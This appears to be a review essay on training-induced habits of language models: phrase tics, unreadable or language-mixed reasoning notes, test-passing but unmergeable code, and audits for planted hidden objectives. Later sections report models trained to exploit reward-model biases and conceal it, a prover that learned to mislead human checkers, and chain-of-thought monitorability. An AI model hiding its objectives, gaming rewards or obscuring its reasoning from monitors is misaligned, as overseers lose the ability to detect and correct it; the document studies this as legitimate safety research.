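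Peng and colleagues then used five reward models to compare each answer with a version that said "Y, not X". Even where the correction was unnecessary, three of the five scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. The original order still scored higher when the two versions had equal scores for general quality. In open models, both supervised fine-tuning and preference training tended to make the construction more common. Preference training is therefore a likely contributor, although the rewards used to train the five commercial models are not public.

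According to Gizmodo, the OpenAI Codex prompt that banned goblins also told the model to avoid platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y". The broader habit of defining things by contrast was still common in a later model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an industry study of 90,000 generated articles in which GPT-6 Astra used contrasts such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often as human writers.

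### Removing overused phrases

Developers can suppress a tic without knowing its cause. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had several models write 2,000 stories each, then divided the frequency of every word and phrase by its frequency in human writing. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did. The ratio is so large partly because the name is rare in human text, but developers can still use the list of overused words and phrases to choose what to suppress.

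The simplest remedy is to ban the token that begins each phrase, but this also bans every harmless word that starts with the same token. With 8,000 banned phrases, it reduced writing quality from about 68 out of 100 to 28. Paech and colleagues' sampler instead waits until a whole banned phrase appears, returns to its first token, makes that token less likely and lets the model continue from there. It removed every banned phrase without reducing quality, and it can also block sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". But the backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and 96% with 8,000.

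To avoid that drawback, they developed a training method called FTPO. It takes the text up to the point where a banned phrase would begin and trains the model to prefer several alternatives over the phrase's first token. The training signal switches off once an alternative is far enough ahead, and a penalty discourages changes to the rest of the vocabulary. They compared FTPO with DPO on the same data. Language models assigned the two quality scores, and vocabulary diversity is measured relative to the original model.

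| Gemma-3-12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO with much less damage, though it was less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, where it removed 66%.

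A complete ban also removes uses that a reader needs. In Peng and colleagues' sample, 45.9% of the models' "not X but Y" sentences made a useful correction. Paech and colleagues' sampler reduces this problem by making the ban adjustable. It multiplies the probability of a phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where s is the ban's strength. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list, a strength of 0.2 lowers the word's probability from 0.99 to 0.0099, which is still well above the 0.0005 of the next candidate, "mural". The sampler discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so it drops "mural" and the essay can still be about tapestries.

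## Reasoning text that people cannot read

A reasoning model writes working notes, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. In mathematics and programming, training often rewards only the final answer, so two sets of notes that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if a person can follow only one of them. Unreadable notes make it harder to check a solution or notice when a model is planning something harmful.

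### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying reinforcement learning to a base model, which had learned only to predict text. They used no demonstrations because they suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers.

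During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

The training did little to keep the model's wording from changing. A KL penalty would normally keep it close to the starting model's, but Guo and colleagues set the penalty's strength to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Small changes in wording could therefore add up to a large one over 10,400 steps.

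Guo and colleagues suggest that the language mixing came from the base model, whose training text was mostly Chinese and English. That would explain which languages the model mixed. But when they applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model, it mixed languages more as training continued, so reinforcement learning must have contributed too.

### Readable demonstrations and a language reward

For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate readable demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. To make the demonstrations, it had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote the reasoning in some of these solutions in a conversational style. Another DeepSeek model used the rewrites as examples for rewriting more of the reasoning and translated it into the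 language of the question, and people checked the results.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns in its reasoning, and DeepSeek changed this to "I" because users found it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the notes.

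Excluding the format reward, a correct answer earns 2 if its notes are entirely in the target language and 1.9 if a tenth of the words are in other languages. A wrong answer earns at most 1, so it cannot score higher than a correct one.

But DeepSeek trained with GRPO, which can magnify a small language reward when the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, just as it magnifies a small length penalty. For example, if three such answers have a language reward of 1 and a fourth has 0.9, the fourth gets an advantage of about −1.7. This might explain some loss of performance, although DeepSeek didn't test it.

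To measure how the language reward affects performance, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained with the reward kept to one language throughout training. It performed about as well in mathematics as the model trained without the reward, and slightly worse in coding. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate them, and the model is about a hundredth the size of R1.

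Scores from the stages of R1's own training show the effect of the demonstrations too. All figures are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after demonstrations | R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
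| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

After training on the demonstrations, R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of demonstrations. Later training recovered the lost points on AIME, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of readable reasoning on scores, because the stages also differed in their data and in how long they trained.

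R1 still mixed languages occasionally, as Nature Asia (2025) noted when *Nature* published the work. It might also reason in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Does mixing languages help?

Language mixing may have spread because it earned more reward. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on. Answers that mixed languages were correct more often than single-language answers to the same question, so training reinforced the mixing.

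QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese mathematics problems. A related model without this kind of training did so in 8.8%. Many of the switches were sensible. For example, the model wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, where the usual Chinese terms are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one.

Li and colleagues blocked all English words when the model answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but rose on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model seems to have switched to English even where it reasoned better in Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found larger gains from allowing only Latin or only Chinese characters, which improved performance by up to 110%.

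Blocking words after training doesn't show whether a model needed to learn to mix languages. QwQ had practised solving problems with both languages available, so it may have done worse because the restriction was unfamiliar. A drone controller may do worse for the same reason if engineers filter its output only after training. DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence because the model trained under the language reward and its performance fell only slightly.

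R1-Zero mixed languages less than its reputation suggests when Li and colleagues tested it. It switched languages in 10.9% of its answers to Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1, which had the language reward. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token.

### Drift from human language

Wording can also move away from ordinary usage within a single language. In an early example from Facebook's AI laboratory, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained bots to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls between them. Each bot's reward was the value of the items it got and did not depend on its English, so when both bots learned from their conversations, they diverged from human language.

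Lewis and colleagues solved this by training only one of the bots. Its partner was a fixed model that imitated human negotiators, so unusual wording was less likely to work. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also gave the learning bot one update on human conversations. It averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the imitating bot.

No partner has to understand a reasoning model's notes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the average KL divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes. Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers sets no limit on drift, since a model could replace its notes with a private code and keep its score. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit how far it can drift.

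They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep notes readable without losing performance. However, their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the notes. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the notes they would but answers correctly with probability p. Its drift is

0.9 log(0.9/p) + 0.1 log(0.1/(1 − p)).

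This is 0 when p is 0.9, 0.14 when p is 0.99 and 0.60 when p is 0.9999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The model drifts because it stops making the mistakes people make, but its notes are as readable as before.

Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, a model that writes the kind of wrong notes a person would write, and then gives the right answer, must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write a correct solution in plain English that people would rarely find. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable notes reduce accuracy, and they have not yet tested this experimentally.

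Their experiments instead test when drift happens. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of written solutions, with five runs of each. To score the notes, they showed other models progressively more of the text, without the question, and checked how often those models guessed the answer the notes led to. In the last two columns below, a negative number means the notes from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation.

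| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Readability to other models | Readability to other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Its notes stayed readable. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and their notes became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model discovers new behaviour. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from three models that differ in many other ways.

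The last column suggests that chance affects how the wording changes. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following one another's notes after reinforcement learning than after imitation, so the runs had probably not converged on one efficient language. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how far they diverged, because all the imitation runs had copied the same solutions.

### Scoring legibility in larger models

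The strangest notes come from larger models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage that the AI evaluation organization METR found in the notes of OpenAI's GPT-5, with fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" separated by stray punctuation. They also cite Jose (2025) and Panfilov et al. (2026), who found unreadable passages in the notes of other leading models.

Such passages seem to be uncommon in the models that outsiders can examine fully. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate reasoning text from 0 (unintelligible or in the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow and in the language of the prompt). To check the ratings, they corrupted good reasoning text, for instance by replacing words with nonsense, and the scores fell to half the maximum or less.

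Emmons and colleagues rated the readability of five models' reasoning on difficult tests, and the models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% despite occasionally using Chinese, and no single piece of reasoning was rated below 2. But the study rated only reasoning that led to correct answers, so it would have missed a model that becomes incoherent when it is stuck. It also covered only models whose full reasoning the researchers could access, which excluded GPT-5.

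Readable sentences can still leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave part of a reasoning model's notes to a much weaker model and checked whether it could finish the problem. They tested about 84,000 sets of notes from 12 open models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and had scored 99.7% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' test, but its notes ranked 11th for usefulness.

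Across all 12 models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with usefulness (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions. They tied for third in accuracy, and their notes ranked first and third for usefulness. Both wrote long, repetitive notes, so the brevity that makes notes quick to read may also make them harder for a weaker model to use.

Even notes that people can follow may not show how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) measured how much each step changed a model's chance of success, then trained a second model to predict this from the text. The second model's predictions for correct solutions remained far from perfect. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026), training models with GRPO made their answers more accurate but did not make the reasoning in their notes more valid.

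### Compression, leftovers or drift

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought*, a LessWrong post, collects several possible explanations for why a model would write nonsense before a correct answer. The reasoning text might be in a more efficient language than English. It might contain leftover tokens that happened to appear in successful answers and that training reinforced along with the useful ones. Or the wording might have drifted at random into something no better or worse than English.

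Editing the notes and letting the model continue could help to separate these explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the strange text | Effect of translating it into plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Accuracy falls | Notes get longer, or accuracy falls |
| Leftover tokens | Little change | Little change |
| Random drift | Accuracy falls | Little change |

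According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that removing the unreadable parts considerably reduced performance. This counts against the idea that they are useless leftovers. But as someone pointed out in reply to the LessWrong post, a model that usually has its own odd text in context may do worse without it, even if the text contains no information.

Tokens can also help a model without meaning anything. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable notes. Each extra token gives the network another round of calculation, whatever the token is. The LessWrong post suggests that filler might also push a failed approach further back in the text, making it easier for the model to try a new one.

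Leftovers can arise because GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same credit. If a verbal stumble is unrelated to success, its reinforcement in correct answers and discouragement in wrong ones should cancel out on average, but they may not in a small sample. R1-Zero's training used 16 answers per question. If half are correct and two contain the stumble, there is a 23% chance that both of those are correct, and training then makes the stumble more common. A Meta paper on its coding model CWM, quoted in another reply to the post, reports that gibberish becomes rarer early in training but can increase later, when some successful answers happen to contain it.

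Compression plausibly explains why a model would switch to a shorter or more precise word in another language, but it is a much less plausible explanation for "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", a phrase OpenAI's o3 wrote in its notes. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* asks why an efficient language would repeat a word, and attributes the phrase to drift. Leftover tokens would explain it at least as well as drift. DeepSeek's language reward would not have discouraged the phrase, since every word is English.

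The LessWrong post also argues that models are unlikely to write strangely in order to hide their thoughts from people, as long as training doesn't reward or penalize the content of the notes, because a model then gains no reward by hiding anything in them.

### Writing for a weaker checker

A developer can reward solutions that a weaker model can check, instead of counting English words. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI before reasoning models were common. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate.

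They then trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, to estimate whether each solution was correct. The prover got the most reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, they trained the verifier on both kinds of solution. Without the sneaky solutions, the prover might have learned to win the verifier's approval through surface features, as chatbots win approval with length and bold type.

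As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though training used only the small model to check them. People became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same process also taught the prover to mislead people.

The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Their method narrowed the gap in later rounds without closing it. The method needs known answers, because otherwise there is no way to tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one. An ordinary reward model would not easily replace the verifier, since Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models did not track how useful notes were to a weaker model.

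## Code that passes its tests and is rejected by maintainers

When a model trains on programming tasks, its reward often depends on whether its code passes a set of tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tests check what a program does, so the reward is unaffected by almost everything else a programmer cares about, including names, comments, duplication, needless error handling and fit with the rest of the project.

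METR's *Research Update* (2025) prints two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any emoji. A human wrote one, and an AI agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) wrote the other. The human used an existing function to count the characters, whereas the agent wrote a new helper that lists every boundary between characters and added three checks that stop the program if an argument has the wrong type. The agent's version also checks whether the number of characters is zero, which is impossible because the code has just calculated that number by adding 1 to the count of boundaries. Deleting this check would not change any test result.

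Training could produce such habits in several ways. If clean and cluttered code earn the same reward, the model's style depends on chance or on the model that training started from. Cluttered code may also earn slightly more reward, because an extra check loses none and occasionally handles a case that a hidden test covers. And if a training task ends when the tests pass, the model never has to extend its own code, so it gets no reward for making that code easy to extend.

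In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Kadam names two plausible causes of wordy code, both familiar from chat answers: reward models' preference for length and GRPO's weak penalty on long wrong answers. Kadam cautions that nobody has directly studied either one's effect on code quality, and found no study of whether models that reason at length also write longer code.

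### Would a maintainer accept it?

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged as written. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. One also had a functional error that the tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

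Four changes is a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) addressed both problems by having four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written changes from five models. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores changes by running tests.

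The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Across all tasks, the models' test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

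Maintainers rejected changes for poor style, but also for breaking other code or not fixing the problem, which are ordinary errors that the tests missed. But code quality did vary between models with similar test results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 60 to 63 test-passing changes in the comparison, and GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the agents, which had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

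A newer benchmark scores code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 projects wrote for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential for merging. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

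These scores mix correctness with quality, but one of Lu and colleagues' examples isolates quality. The task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and print every warning in a program through it. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

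### Agents that extend their own code

Such shortcuts matter most when somebody has to change the code again. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents build a program and then extend it repeatedly. In one of the 36 problems, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for other programming languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. Each request describes only what the program should do. The agent works from its own earlier code, without the earlier conversation, and never sees the tests.

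Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the concentration of complexity in a few tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

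Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%. If it instead puts the feature in two new functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each, erosion falls to 44%.

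The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Across 15 models, erosion rose over the course of the problem in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the repeated logic into its own function.

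For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects:

| Measure | Agents' code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in verbosity is large, with only 18 of the 473 human projects more verbose than the agents' average. The difference in rates per step is harder to interpret, because an agent's step is one new feature, while a human project's step is the gap between two of up to 30 randomly sampled changes, which may be close together or far apart in the project's history.

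In SlopCodeBench, even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed a whole problem. The benchmark therefore measures habits that appear in agents' code whether or not the code works.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt, listing the kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. Each cell gives the result with the plain prompt, then the result with the added instructions.

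| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.31 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 10.7% / 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 14.8% / 9.2% |

The code started out cleaner but generally declined at about the same rate as before, though GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of the problems. A cleaner start still helps, because if erosion rises by 0.026 per step, code that starts 0.2 lower takes about eight steps to reach the other code's starting level, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight steps.

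However, the cleaner code did not pass more tests. If erosion were the main reason agents fail at later steps, reducing it this much should have helped. Verbosity may also have improved partly because the prompt listed some of the same habits that the measure counts.

### Which remedies hold up

Many other techniques reportedly improve AI-written code, but they often call the model several times and are compared with a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Kadam therefore compared ten techniques with best-of-n sampling at the same number of calls. The ranking that picks the best solution relies heavily on a static analyzer, or linter, which looks for faults in code without running it.

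| Remedy | Result in Kadam's tests |
|---|---|
| Asking for quality, or for a plan first | With a single call, more maintainability issues on every model |
| Revision by the same model, or review by a second one | Mostly no better than best-of-n |
| Returning the linter's complaints to the model until they are fixed | Fewer complaints than best-of-n, but an AI judge rated the code lower than best-of-n's on every model |
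| Further training for quality | Better than best-of-n only on the linter's own counts |

The prompting result seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, but even the baseline prompt in Kadam's maintainability tests stated a quality requirement, so the technique had less to add. In SlopCodeBench, the prompt also named specific habits, and the agents were building whole programs.

Rewarding quality during training risks teaching the model only to satisfy the linter. In one study in Kadam's review, a model rewarded for quality alone learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no faults. Methods that avoided this also rewarded correctness. Kadam's own training experiments included a reward that combined tests with a linter, but the benefit still appeared only in the linter's counts. As with corrections for length, a remedy can improve the measure it targets without improving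 the output.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one did better than a single attempt on their main target, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse than it. Even if all 66 were only as good as best-of-n, one or two would appear to beat it by chance at 95% confidence.

Best-of-n is a modest remedy too. It multiplies the compute needed, and on both Gemma models in the main comparison, the solutions it selected passed fewer hidden tests as n grew. A more capable model may help more than any of these techniques, since maintainability rose with general capability across the 13 models Kadam tested.

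### Twice the output without a higher share of reverts

If agents' code is this hard to maintain, companies that rely on it should eventually see the damage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such damage by following 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests (proposed changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

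The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. These results come from real work rather than a benchmark, and they are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

A revert undoes a whole change, usually because the change broke something and people noticed quickly. Developers have no reason to revert untidy code that works. Suppose an agent copies a 50-line function instead of reusing it. Both copies work, so the change stays. A year later a developer fixes a bug in one copy and misses the other, and the repair is recorded as another bug fix. At the company, bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

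He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the revert share fell even though developers had more reverts to deal with. People also can only revert a change if they find the problem with it, and human review became less common as automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

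The share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended. Adopting AI raised output by only 12% in repositories created before 2022, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, but by about 44% in newer ones. METR's reviewers, by contrast, judged changes to large, mature projects with strict standards.

A better test would measure how much work it takes to change the code later, but the evidence is mixed. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, some of the same researchers found a lasting rise in linter warnings and code complexity. But He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which new developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and it did not find that the code was harder to maintain. A rise in measured complexity may therefore create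 less work for the next developer than the scores suggest, particularly if that developer also uses AI.

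## Finding habits that nobody thought to measure

Most measurements of style test for a habit that someone already suspects, such as padding or duplicated code, so they won't reveal habits that their designers never considered. To learn whether investigators can find a habit without knowing what to look for, researchers have planted secret habits in models and asked others to work out what is wrong.

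### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents that presented 52 fictional biases of reward models as real. These included preferences for numbers with at least one decimal place, for answers that give a chemical element's atomic number in brackets, and for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these biases in its answers, and finally to hide that it was doing so.

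The model also began to exploit biases it had only seen described. Its training had evidently taught it a general rule, to do whatever reward models are supposed to favour, rather than just a set of separate tricks. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a soup recipe would have found only one symptom, and would still have to connect it to the model's habits with atomic numbers and decimal places to find the cause.

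Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using searches of the training data, tools that analyse a model's internal activity, and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, say such audits take tens of researcher-hours.

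One of the unusual prompts asks the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Training a model to hide its objective mainly changes how it answers as the assistant, so what it writes as the user may still reveal the objective.

The result doesn't show whether the fourth team needed the weights, the data or both. The training data was also unusually helpful because it described the biases in plain words. A chatbot's ordinary training data is unlikely to include a document explaining that the chatbot is rewarded for mentioning goblins.

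### Clues in the next-word scores

Kocher and colleagues looked for the 52 biases in an open copy of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, by comparing it with the original Llama. They gave both models the same passages of ordinary text. At each position, they subtracted the original model's score for each possible next token from the trained model's score and listed the tokens with the largest increases. With their recommended settings, this produces 30,000 lists of 100 tokens, from the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages. They then identified the tokens that appeared most often across the lists.

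The method works because training on a topic can slightly raise the scores of related words even where they don't fit. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the biases. Versions of "AI" took the top four places, "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the biases) came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Colours also came up with Spanish and multilingual passages. This matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, which the original experiment had held back for testing.

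Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to biases because they already had a list of the biases. Someone without that list would learn less from tokens such as "math" or "population", which could point to many habits. The method also needs the original model and the scores for all possible next tokens, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

### Replacing the teams with an AI agent

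People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project with several authors at Anthropic, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, becoming steadily more cheerful during a conversation, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Each model learned its habit from either example conversations or documents about the habit, and was then trained in one of two ways not to admit to it.

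The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
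| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper model. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

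The agent reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model, because flattery appeared in ordinary answers. But success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its habit. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, and in 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. This suggests that the model in Marks and colleagues' audit, which also learned from documents, may have been easier to investigate than one that learned a habit from rewards.

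Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, expands a list of starting instructions into conversations with the model under test. Its transcripts helped the agent find models that deferred to users who were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 investigations with the transcripts and 17 without. They made the agent worse at finding a habit of protecting animals by withholding information, which it found in 37 investigations with the transcripts and 60 without. Petri's default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and the agent relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself. Anthropic released Petri 2.0 with new scenarios in 2026, but an auditor that starts from a list of scenarios will always test some behaviours more thoroughly than others.

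An investigator can also have the evidence and misinterpret it. Petri's summaries directly described one model's rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

### Letting a model propose the differences

When no habit has been planted, developers can compare a model's answers with those of another model or an earlier version. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates this comparison. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other language models judge which answer in each new pair shows more of the trait. They judge each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the system discards traits on which the judges barely agree or the compared models barely differ. It then looks for further traits in the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

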